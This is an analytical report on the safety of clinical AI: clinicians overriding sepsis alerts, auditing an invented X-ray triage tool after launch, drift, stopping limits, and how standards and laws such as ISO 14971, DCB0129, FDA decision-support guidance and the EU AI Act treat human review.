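Overriding an alert can be the safest response. Scientific American describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs.

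The nurse in charge told Hart to go ahead with the fluids because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital wouldn't comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and doesn't replace it. This is Hart's account, so it can't establish how much harm the fluids would have done.

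The woman may well have had sepsis, but the order for fluids could still have been dangerous, because the protocol went straight from the prediction to a treatment that didn't suit her kidneys. Testing the sepsis model's accuracy would never find this hazard. The hospital could find it by simulating a patient with both a sepsis flag and a dialysis catheter and checking whether anyone starts the fluids.

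Rules about overriding can make such errors harder to stop. Beebe described a similar problem in a Wall Street Journal article summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. An alert flagged one of her patients as having sepsis, but she was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. The hospital required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception. If no doctor is free, a nurse under that rule has to wait, break the rule or give a treatment she believes is wrong.

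A safer protocol would have the alert trigger an immediate examination and would list a few reasons to pause before giving fluids, such as dialysis or heart failure. A nurse could pause treatment for any of these reasons while a doctor decides. This might delay fluids for some patients who need them, so the hospital should measure how often nurses pause treatment, how long the decision takes and what happens to the patients.

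### Looking for unsafe releases after launch

Rereading a random sample of the released films is as inefficient after launch as it is in a test. In the invented example, four of the 6,000 released films are critical, and each has a 95% chance of being left out of a sample of 300. The sample therefore misses all four about 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴) and includes at least one only about 18.5% of the time.

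| Critical films among the 6,000 released | Chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 60 | 95% |

If the tool released 12 critical films instead of four, the audit would probably still find none of them. It could detect a large failure, such as a fault that made the tool release 60 critical films. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original four, radiologists would have to reread about 3,160 films, more than half of those released.

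As in the test, rereading the films of released patients who later got worse is more efficient. If 90 patients got worse, including three of the four with critical films, radiologists can find all three by rereading those 90 patients' films. After launch, software could search for these patients every week by linking each released film to later visits, scans, diagnoses and deaths.

These links miss patients who go to another hospital or recover without treatment. They also take time, because a patient has to get worse or receive a diagnosis first. For a slow disease such as breast cancer, the hospital might wait two years, as in the MASAI trial.

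Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, such as a confusing label on a screen. But staff can report only what they notice, and a doctor treating a collapsed lung may not know that the tool released an X-ray showing it two days earlier. The hospital can show the tool's earlier decision in the patient's record and let staff report a problem from the same screen. Each report should include the score, the software version, the cut-off and the time of each step, so that investigators can tell whether the model, the message or the response failed.

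The VA's queue shows how long a fault can last when nobody looks for it. According to VA OIG, the department rated the risk as major in severity, frequent and very difficult to detect. A failure mode and effects analysis scores these same three qualities. A daily count of orders sent and received, like the invented hospital's count of films, would have made the fault much easier to detect.

### Noticing that the tool has changed

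A tool can become less safe when its patients, equipment or surroundings change. Engineers call this drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) mentions problems that arose when the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. A new scanner, a different laboratory test or a change in referral rules could cause similar problems.

The quickest warning signs don't depend on knowing patients' diagnoses. At its 2% threshold, the invented tool flags 11.7% of films, or about 82 in a week with 700 films. Chance alone would rarely move that number below 65 or above 99, so a week with 50 flags would justify an immediate investigation, long before the hospital knew which patients had been harmed. The hospital should also track the share of films without a score and the spread of the scores, separately for each X-ray machine.

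The daily number of flags can stay steady while the tool becomes less safe. If the tool began to miss ten more critical films in 10,000 but flagged ten more harmless ones, the total wouldn't change. The hospital therefore has to combine these daily counts with its slower search for missed patients, and repeat the test on known critical films whenever something important changes. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after changes to the model, its instructions, its sources of information or the screen it appears on.

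Many hospitals don't do basic checks on their predictive models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that used these models. In that study, 61% of the hospitals evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after launch, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or withdraw their models.

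### When the alert changes the outcome

After launch, an alert's predictions can look wrong because doctors acted on them and prevented harm. Suppose a tool flags 400 patients, of whom 100 would get dangerously worse without extra treatment, and misses 20 others who get worse. If doctors act on the flags and prevent 60 of the 100 cases, the records show only 40 flagged patients who got worse.

| Measure | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
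|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who got worse | 100 of 400 (25%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Patients who got worse and had a flag | 100 of 120 (83%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The tool seems to have become less accurate because it helped patients. If the developer retrained the model on these records, it could learn to underestimate the same warning signs and stop flagging patients who need treatment. This is less of a problem for the X-ray tool, because a radiologist can still see the collapsed lung on the film after the patient has recovered.

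Comparing patients whose doctors responded quickly to an alert with the rest doesn't establish that the faster response improved their outcomes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University followed a sepsis alert called TREWS in five hospitals for two years. Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the others, according to the American Medical Association. Fewer of them died in hospital. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve the outcome by itself.

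A hospital could test the alert fairly by randomly assigning wards to start using it at different times, then comparing wards that use it with wards that haven't started yet. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomisation where possible and, where it isn't, other methods designed to distinguish cause and effect from coincidence.

CHAI, a US coalition that writes standards for health AI, advises judging a sepsis tool partly by whether clinicians confirm alerts within three hours and then start treatment. A hospital that used only these measures could count a refusal like Hart's as a failure. It would also count automation bias as success, because clinicians who accept every alert have the best confirmation rate. Hospitals should therefore also measure deaths, complications and harm from unnecessary treatment.

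### When to switch the tool off

The hospital should decide before launch which results will make it stop using the tool, because afterwards staff will be used to it and may find reasons to continue. Some faults should make the hospital stop immediately, such as linking scores to the wrong patients or releasing films that the tool never read. If an unsafe release leads to a death, the hospital should start an investigation the same day, even though one death can't show that the miss rate has changed.

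For less obvious problems, the hospital can set a limit on the number of unsafe releases. Suppose its tool may release at most 1% of critical films, and the hospital will stop the tool if it finds five unsafe releases among 200 critical films. A tool that releases exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of being stopped even though it meets the limit. One that releases 4% has about a 90% chance of being stopped.

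Those figures assume that the hospital finds every unsafe release. If its audits and record searches find only half, the chance of stopping the tool that releases 4% falls to about 37%, so a stopping limit works well only if the hospital searches thoroughly for missed patients. The hospital should also act as soon as it finds the fifth unsafe release, without waiting for all 200 critical films.

Stopping the tool could make urgent films wait longer if nobody has planned for the extra work, because radiologists would have to read the 6,000 films in every 10,000 that it used to release. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a tested fallback before full launch. The invented hospital could practise by switching the tool off for a day each quarter and measuring how long critical films wait. If the hospital can no longer read all its films without the tool, its managers will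 find it hard to switch it off when patients are in danger.

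## What standards and laws require

The hypothetical hospital set its own limits. Its tool may release at most 1% of critical films, and the hospital will stop using it after five unsafe releases among 200 critical films. None of the standards, laws or guidance documents described below specifies these limits. Most require someone to look for hazards, and several call for clinicians to be able to question a tool's output, but few call for evidence that clinicians catch its errors.

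A standard binds a company only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Two international standards apply to medical devices in general. ISO 14971 covers risk, and IEC 62366-1 covers the mistakes people make when they use a device. In England, DCB0129 applies to makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. BS 30440 is a British standard for auditing healthcare AI. In the US, the regulator, FDA, has guidance on which decision support software counts as a medical device, and separate rules cover decision support in certified health-record systems. The European Union has a medical device regulation and the AI Act. Voluntary guidance includes the CHAI coalition's sepsis test framework, CHAI's guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting early clinical studies.

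| Document | Whom it binds | List of hazards and severity grades | Human review | Proof that review works | Acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Device makers, through regulators | Both | Only if the maker relies on it | Yes, if the maker relies on it | None; the maker sets its own criteria |
| IEC 62366-1 | Device makers, through regulators | Hazards from use, with severity | No | Tests of whether people can use the device safely | None |
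| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Software makers and care providers in England | Both | Only if it controls a risk | Yes, if it controls a risk | None; an example risk matrix |
| BS 30440 | Nobody; makers can choose an audit | Evidence of safety | Depends on the product | Evidence of safe use in clinical work | None |
| FDA decision support guidance | Nobody; it interprets a law | No | Clinicians must be able to check exempt software | No, though FDA may ask for usability tests | None |
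| US record certification rules | Developers of certified record systems | Risk analysis, no set grades | No | No | None |
| EU device regulation | Device makers | Both | No general rule | Only as part of controlling risk | None |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Makers of high-risk AI, from 2027 or 2028 | Risks, no set grades | Yes | No specific test | None; the maker sets thresholds before testing |
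| CHAI sepsis framework | Nobody | Failure analysis | Favours manual screening after an alert | Partly | None |
| CHAI and Joint Commission guidance | Nobody | Risk assessment, no set grades | No specific rule | No specific test | None |
| DECIDE-AI | Nobody; researchers can follow it | Errors and harms in the study | Description of how people used the tool | Reports of when users disagreed with it | None |

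Regulators can agree on a performance threshold for one product, as the FDA did for a diabetic eye-screening system. A single threshold for all tools would be hard to defend because some missed conditions are far more urgent than others.

### Risk and use errors in medical devices

ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, sets out a process for managing the risks of a medical device. The maker describes the intended use and any foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares each risk with criteria it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, the maker should first change the design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and instructions only for what remains. It also has to check that each measure works and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. The standard explicitly leaves the maker to decide what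 level of risk is acceptable.

The duty to check each risk control can apply to clinician review. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool accepts the risk of a missed collapsed lung because a radiologist reads every film. The radiologist's review is then a risk control, so the maker needs evidence that it works, such as the share of the tool's misses that radiologists catch. If the maker only writes "the clinician remains responsible" in the manual, it is relying on an instruction, which is the weakest kind of control.

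BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide from 2023, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It covers hazards such as unrepresentative data, models that change after release, and people trusting the output too much, but it doesn't specify how much excess trust is acceptable.

IEC 62366-1 focuses more on how people use the device. The maker identifies situations in which a use error could cause harm, then tests the finished design with typical users. A use error is something a person does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the person expected. A wrong score from the model isn't a use error, although failing to notice it could be. A maker might therefore demonstrate that radiologists can open flagged films and dismiss alerts correctly without testing them on a wrong score.

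Planting wrong scores in the usability test would close that gap, but these tests are usually small. FDA's human factors guidance suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. If 15 radiologists each saw one planted error and all of them caught it, the true miss rate could still be about 18%. A test of that size can reveal a confusing screen, but it is too small to show that review reliably catches wrong scores.

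### England's standards and the risk matrix

DCB0129 requires makers, and DCB0160 requires care providers, to manage clinical risks, document them and appoint a clinical safety officer. Each organisation keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case. It is useful to cover both makers and providers because a maker can't know who will be on duty when its tool flags an image, and a hospital can't inspect the model's training. NHS England tells makers in its guidance that following ISO 14971 doesn't replace DCB0129, because DCB0129 has its own requirements.

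Both standards rate risk by combining severity with likelihood. The guidance that accompanies them offers this example matrix, which organisations can adapt:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

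One death counts as major, and several deaths count as catastrophic. A risk rated 1 is acceptable. A risk rated 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit, and a risk rated 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. The organisation must reduce a risk rated 4, and a risk rated 5 is unacceptable.

The matrix describes likelihood in words, such as "negligible" or "almost certain", so the rating depends on whether the assessor considers one film or a year of films. The invented hospital reads about 36,400 films a year. At a cut-off of 0.3%, its tool releases four critical films in 10,000, or about 15 a year. If one in five of those patients died, the hospital would expect three deaths a year. The risk of death per film would be below one in 10,000, which an assessor could call very low, giving a tolerable rating of 2. But at least one death within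 the year would be almost certain, which gives an unacceptable rating of 5. Before rating anything, the hospital should write down which unit it will use and the missed-critical rate it will allow.

NHS England's pages differ on the legal force of these standards. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that they are legally required to comply. *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty than complying. Parliament has strengthened the underlying law. Since 7 July 2025, information standards of this kind can carry a duty to comply, and since 5 February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. Revised versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 will probably use these powers. Until then, a contract may be the surest way for a hospital to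 hold a supplier to DCB0129.

The current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018. Before the review, NHS England held 11 focus groups with makers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and identified AI governance as a gap. Participants also wanted clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply, and many supported stricter requirements for riskier products. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The next step is a published response with proposals for revising the standards.

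Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis argued in *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Digital Health* (2022) that existing standards gave too little insight into using AI safely. They compiled four general hazards from UK policy documents: a wrong result, a failure that the software reports, incorrect use and ineffective use. The list has no separate entry for a failure that the software doesn't report, such as when staff assume a film has been cleared but the tool never analysed it. The paper also leaves likelihood out of scope, so a hospital would have to estimate it before using the risk matrix.

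BS 30440, published in 2023, is a voluntary British standard for auditing healthcare AI products. Its criteria cover a product from its first design to its monitoring in use, and include clinical benefit, performance and safe integration into clinical work. A hospital could ask suppliers for an audit against the standard. The audit would show that a maker had evidence for its performance claims, but the hospital would still have to decide whether that performance was good enough for its own patients.

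### Which software escapes FDA review

Under a US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, some decision support software isn't a medical device, so its maker doesn't need FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern of repeated measurements.
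2. It uses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software must meet all four criteria to qualify for the exemption. The hypothetical X-ray tool analyses an image, so it is a device no matter how carefully radiologists check its output. The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients, although other FDA policies may leave some of that software unregulated.

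The 2026 guidance loosens enforcement for software that fails only the third condition because it gives a single recommendation. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software as long as only one option is clinically appropriate. Several of the guidance's examples differ from an exempt or tolerated version by one detail.

| Software for clinicians | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
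| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Not a device | The clinician has the time and information to check |
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device rules not enforced | One output, with time to check it |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time to check |
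| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Device rules not enforced | One output, which a clinician reviews |
| Does the same but also analyses the image | Device | Analyses an image |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis from the patient's record | Device | Specific and urgent |

FDA treats software for urgent decisions differently because people under time pressure are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion. In the 2022 version of the guidance, urgency counted against software under the third condition. According to National Law Review, it now counts mainly under the fourth. FDA's leniency applies only to software that fails the third condition alone, so an urgent tool can't benefit from it.

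The boundary between exempt software and devices is still unclear. At a public meeting recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still be exempt. Developers will often have to judge for themselves whether a clinician has enough time.

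FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing the intended patients, the data the software uses, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and any missing or unexpected values for the patient. The guidance gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool is a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose which information from the record it uses, whether the test data were independent, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. This is so even though the maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and the clinician has plenty of time.

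The same condition applies to LLMs, and the official said that an LLM could meet it. That may be difficult in practice, because an LLM can write a convincing reason for its advice that doesn't reflect how it produced the advice. A clinician who checks the reason hasn't necessarily checked the real basis for the advice. Showing the guideline or study behind the advice is more useful, if the source supports it.

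The FDA allows a diagnostic tool to show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software itself may estimate those probabilities. If it assigns a high probability to a wrong diagnosis, the clinician would not see the other diagnoses they need to consider. An assessor should test how often the diagnosis is wrong when the tool shows only one.

The law lets the US health secretary end the exemption for a particular kind of software, after a public process, if that software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government needs evidence of harm to do this, which is hard to collect when the software's makers have no duty to report harm.

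### Decision support in certified record systems

Medicare ties some payments to the use of certified record systems, which gives US hospitals a financial reason to buy them. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers that supply a predictive tool as part of a certified system to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in testing. Developers must also analyse and reduce risks to qualities such as validity, fairness and safety, and publish a summary of how they do so.

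These rules can cover software that isn't a medical device, and they give a hospital some of the information it needs to plan a local test. They don't require the developer to test whether clinicians notice wrong predictions. A hospital that builds its own model, or buys one from a company other than its record system supplier, may get none of this information.

In December 2025, the health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would cut many certification criteria, including these model information requirements. The requirements stay in force unless a final rule removes them, and the final rule may differ from the proposal. Hospitals can write the same disclosures into their contracts so that they keep getting the information even if the requirements are removed.

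### Europe's device law and the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) treats software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. It has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a clinician can check. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess the maker's evidence. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and highest if it could cause death or irreversible damage. Makers must manage risks throughout the product's life and reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible.

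The AI Act adds rules for high-risk AI, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 9 requires a risk management process covering intended use and foreseeable misuse. Before selling a system, the maker must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined in advance. The invented hospital's limit of 1% of critical films, with a confidence interval, would be such a threshold. The maker chooses the number, so an assessor should check whether the threshold applies to missed critical cases or only to overall accuracy.

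Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign this work to people with suitable training and authority. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. A screen with a warning and an override button could look compliant even if radiologists miss half of the tool's errors. Finding that out would require a test with planted errors.

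For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the same article generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medicine, so the maker and the hospital decide whether one person, two people or no one checks a prediction.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act, postponed them. They will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. The new duties generally don't cover systems already on the market before the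 relevant date unless their makers change the design significantly, so an older tool could stay in use for years under weaker rules than a new one.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one official standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the others. A maker that follows such a standard is legally presumed to have met the requirement it covers. Without one for human oversight, makers have little official help in deciding what evidence would satisfy Article 14.

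Some of the AI Act's requirements may never apply in full, because the 2026 law added a paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that allows exceptions where product law protects people at least as well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Makers can reasonably argue that Article 9 adds mostly duplicate paperwork, because the device regulation already covers risk management. The argument is weaker for Article 14, because the device regulation has no specific rule on automation bias or on a person's power to stop an AI system.

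Separately, as part of a plan to simplify device regulation, the European Commission (2025) proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products in that part. This is still a proposal, and the date in law remains 2028.

### Voluntary guidance with more specific tests

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis prediction tools, which nobody is required to follow, has the most detailed list of measurements. According to CHAI, people from Amazon, Microsoft, MIT, MedStar and Mayo Clinic Platform led the group that worked on it in late 2024 and early 2025. The group's members included hospitals, technology companies and patient organisations.

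The framework recommends reporting positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 90%. Fixing the sensitivity makes tools easier to compare, because a maker can't raise the predictive value by accepting a lower sensitivity. The 90% level is also demanding. When the second version of Epic's sepsis model used thresholds that caught only 60% of cases, at most about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That share would almost certainly fall at a sensitivity of 90%. Even then, a tool would miss ten of every 100 patients with sepsis, and the framework doesn't specify whether this is acceptable.

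CHAI also recommends doing a failure analysis, looking for groups of patients in whom the model does badly, and monitoring the false negative rate after launch. Many entries have blank spaces for how often to measure something and whether the developer or the hospital should do it. A hospital that adopts the list still has to assign each task to someone, or the monitoring may never happen.

One of the measures tests how clinicians respond to false sepsis alerts. It compares patients who had false alerts while the software hid them with similar patients after the alerts became visible. Suppose each period had 200 false alerts, and doctors gave intravenous antibiotics to 30 of those patients when alerts were hidden and 50 when they were visible. The alerts may have led to about 20 unnecessary treatments. Other changes between the periods could also explain the difference, but the comparison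 takes few resources and uses real patients.

The framework has no matching measure for patients whom the tool misses. A hospital could add one by comparing how quickly these patients got antibiotics before and after clinicians could see the scores. If treatment became slower, the tool might be giving clinicians false reassurance.

The Joint Commission and CHAI published broader guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, protect patients' data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. These steps make somebody responsible for finding problems. The guidance doesn't give a method for deciding how many missed patients are too many.

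DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, is for the first studies in which clinicians use an AI tool on real patients. Researchers who follow it report errors and harms, how easy the tool was to use, when clinicians disagreed with the tool and when they changed their minds because of it. From this, a reader can often work out how many wrong outputs clinicians rejected. But the guideline covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still show that clinicians' review of the outputs works badly.

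### Reporting harm

Device law also requires makers to report serious incidents to regulators. In the EU, they have at most 15 days to do so, or 10 days if the incident involves a death and two days if it is a serious threat to public health. Makers must also collect safety data throughout a device's life. The AI Act's reporting duty, once it applies, will add little for medical devices, because for them it covers only breaches of fundamental rights that the device rules don't already cover.

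In the US, a device maker generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker.

A missed critical film may not clearly fit these categories. FDA's rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If a maker states that its tool detects 95% of critical films, it could treat each miss as part of the expected 5%. Only a hospital or maker that counts misses over time would notice if the miss rate rose to 10%, so purchase contracts should require makers to share aggregate miss rates in addition to reports of individual injuries.

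These reporting rules don't cover US software that meets the exemption for checkable decision support, because it isn't a device. If the software gives harmful advice and a doctor follows it, the hospital may record a medical error without anyone telling the maker or the FDA. Confidential reporting of the kind CHAI and the Joint Commission recommend could identify some of these cases, but only if clinicians recognise that the software contributed.

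### Should a clinician's ability to check lighten regulation?

Companies and regulators have argued over the US exemption for years. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes how the 2022 guidance narrowed it, so many products lost an exemption their makers had expected. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that the 2022 text set a "dismal record" for pushback. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*, report that FDA described the 2026 version as part of an effort to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

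One argument for a lighter rule is that a doctor who reads the guideline behind a software suggestion is in much the same position as one who looks up the answer in a textbook, which FDA doesn't review. Device review also costs money and can delay improvements, such as an update to match a new guideline. Delay can harm patients too, since clinicians in several studies made fewer errors with an LLM's help. FDA review before sale also wouldn't show how a particular hospital has set up its alerts or whether anyone reads them.

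DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, accepts the principle but objects that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. The evidence supports this objection, since physicians who could see CORA's sources still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Omissions are a bigger problem for the exemption, because reviewing the basis for a recommendation helps a doctor judge what the software suggested but may not reveal what it left out. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and they occurred in the kind of non-urgent written advice that is most likely to qualify for the exemption. FDA recognises in its guidance that automation bias can make people fail to act because nothing prompted them, but its main remedy is to give clinicians more information about the recommendations they receive.

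The two sides disagree partly because the legal test is whether software is intended to let a clinician check it, not how often clinicians succeed. Clinicians could catch 90% of the dangerous errors from one exempt tool and only 65% from another, even if the two had equally good labels. At the March meeting, the FDA official said that the agency has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would demonstrate independent review, though it may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies.

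A compromise would keep the exemption but make it depend on a test with planted errors, including omissions. To show that clinicians catch more than 80% of errors, a maker could plant 100 errors across many clinicians and pass if they caught at least 87. A tool would have about a 5% chance of passing if clinicians' true catch rate was 80%, and about an 88% chance if it was 90%. The study would be modest for a large company, but repeating it for every software update would burden a small one. Requiring repeats only for changes to the model, the explanation or the screen would reduce that burden, because these changes are the most likely to affect what clinicians notice.
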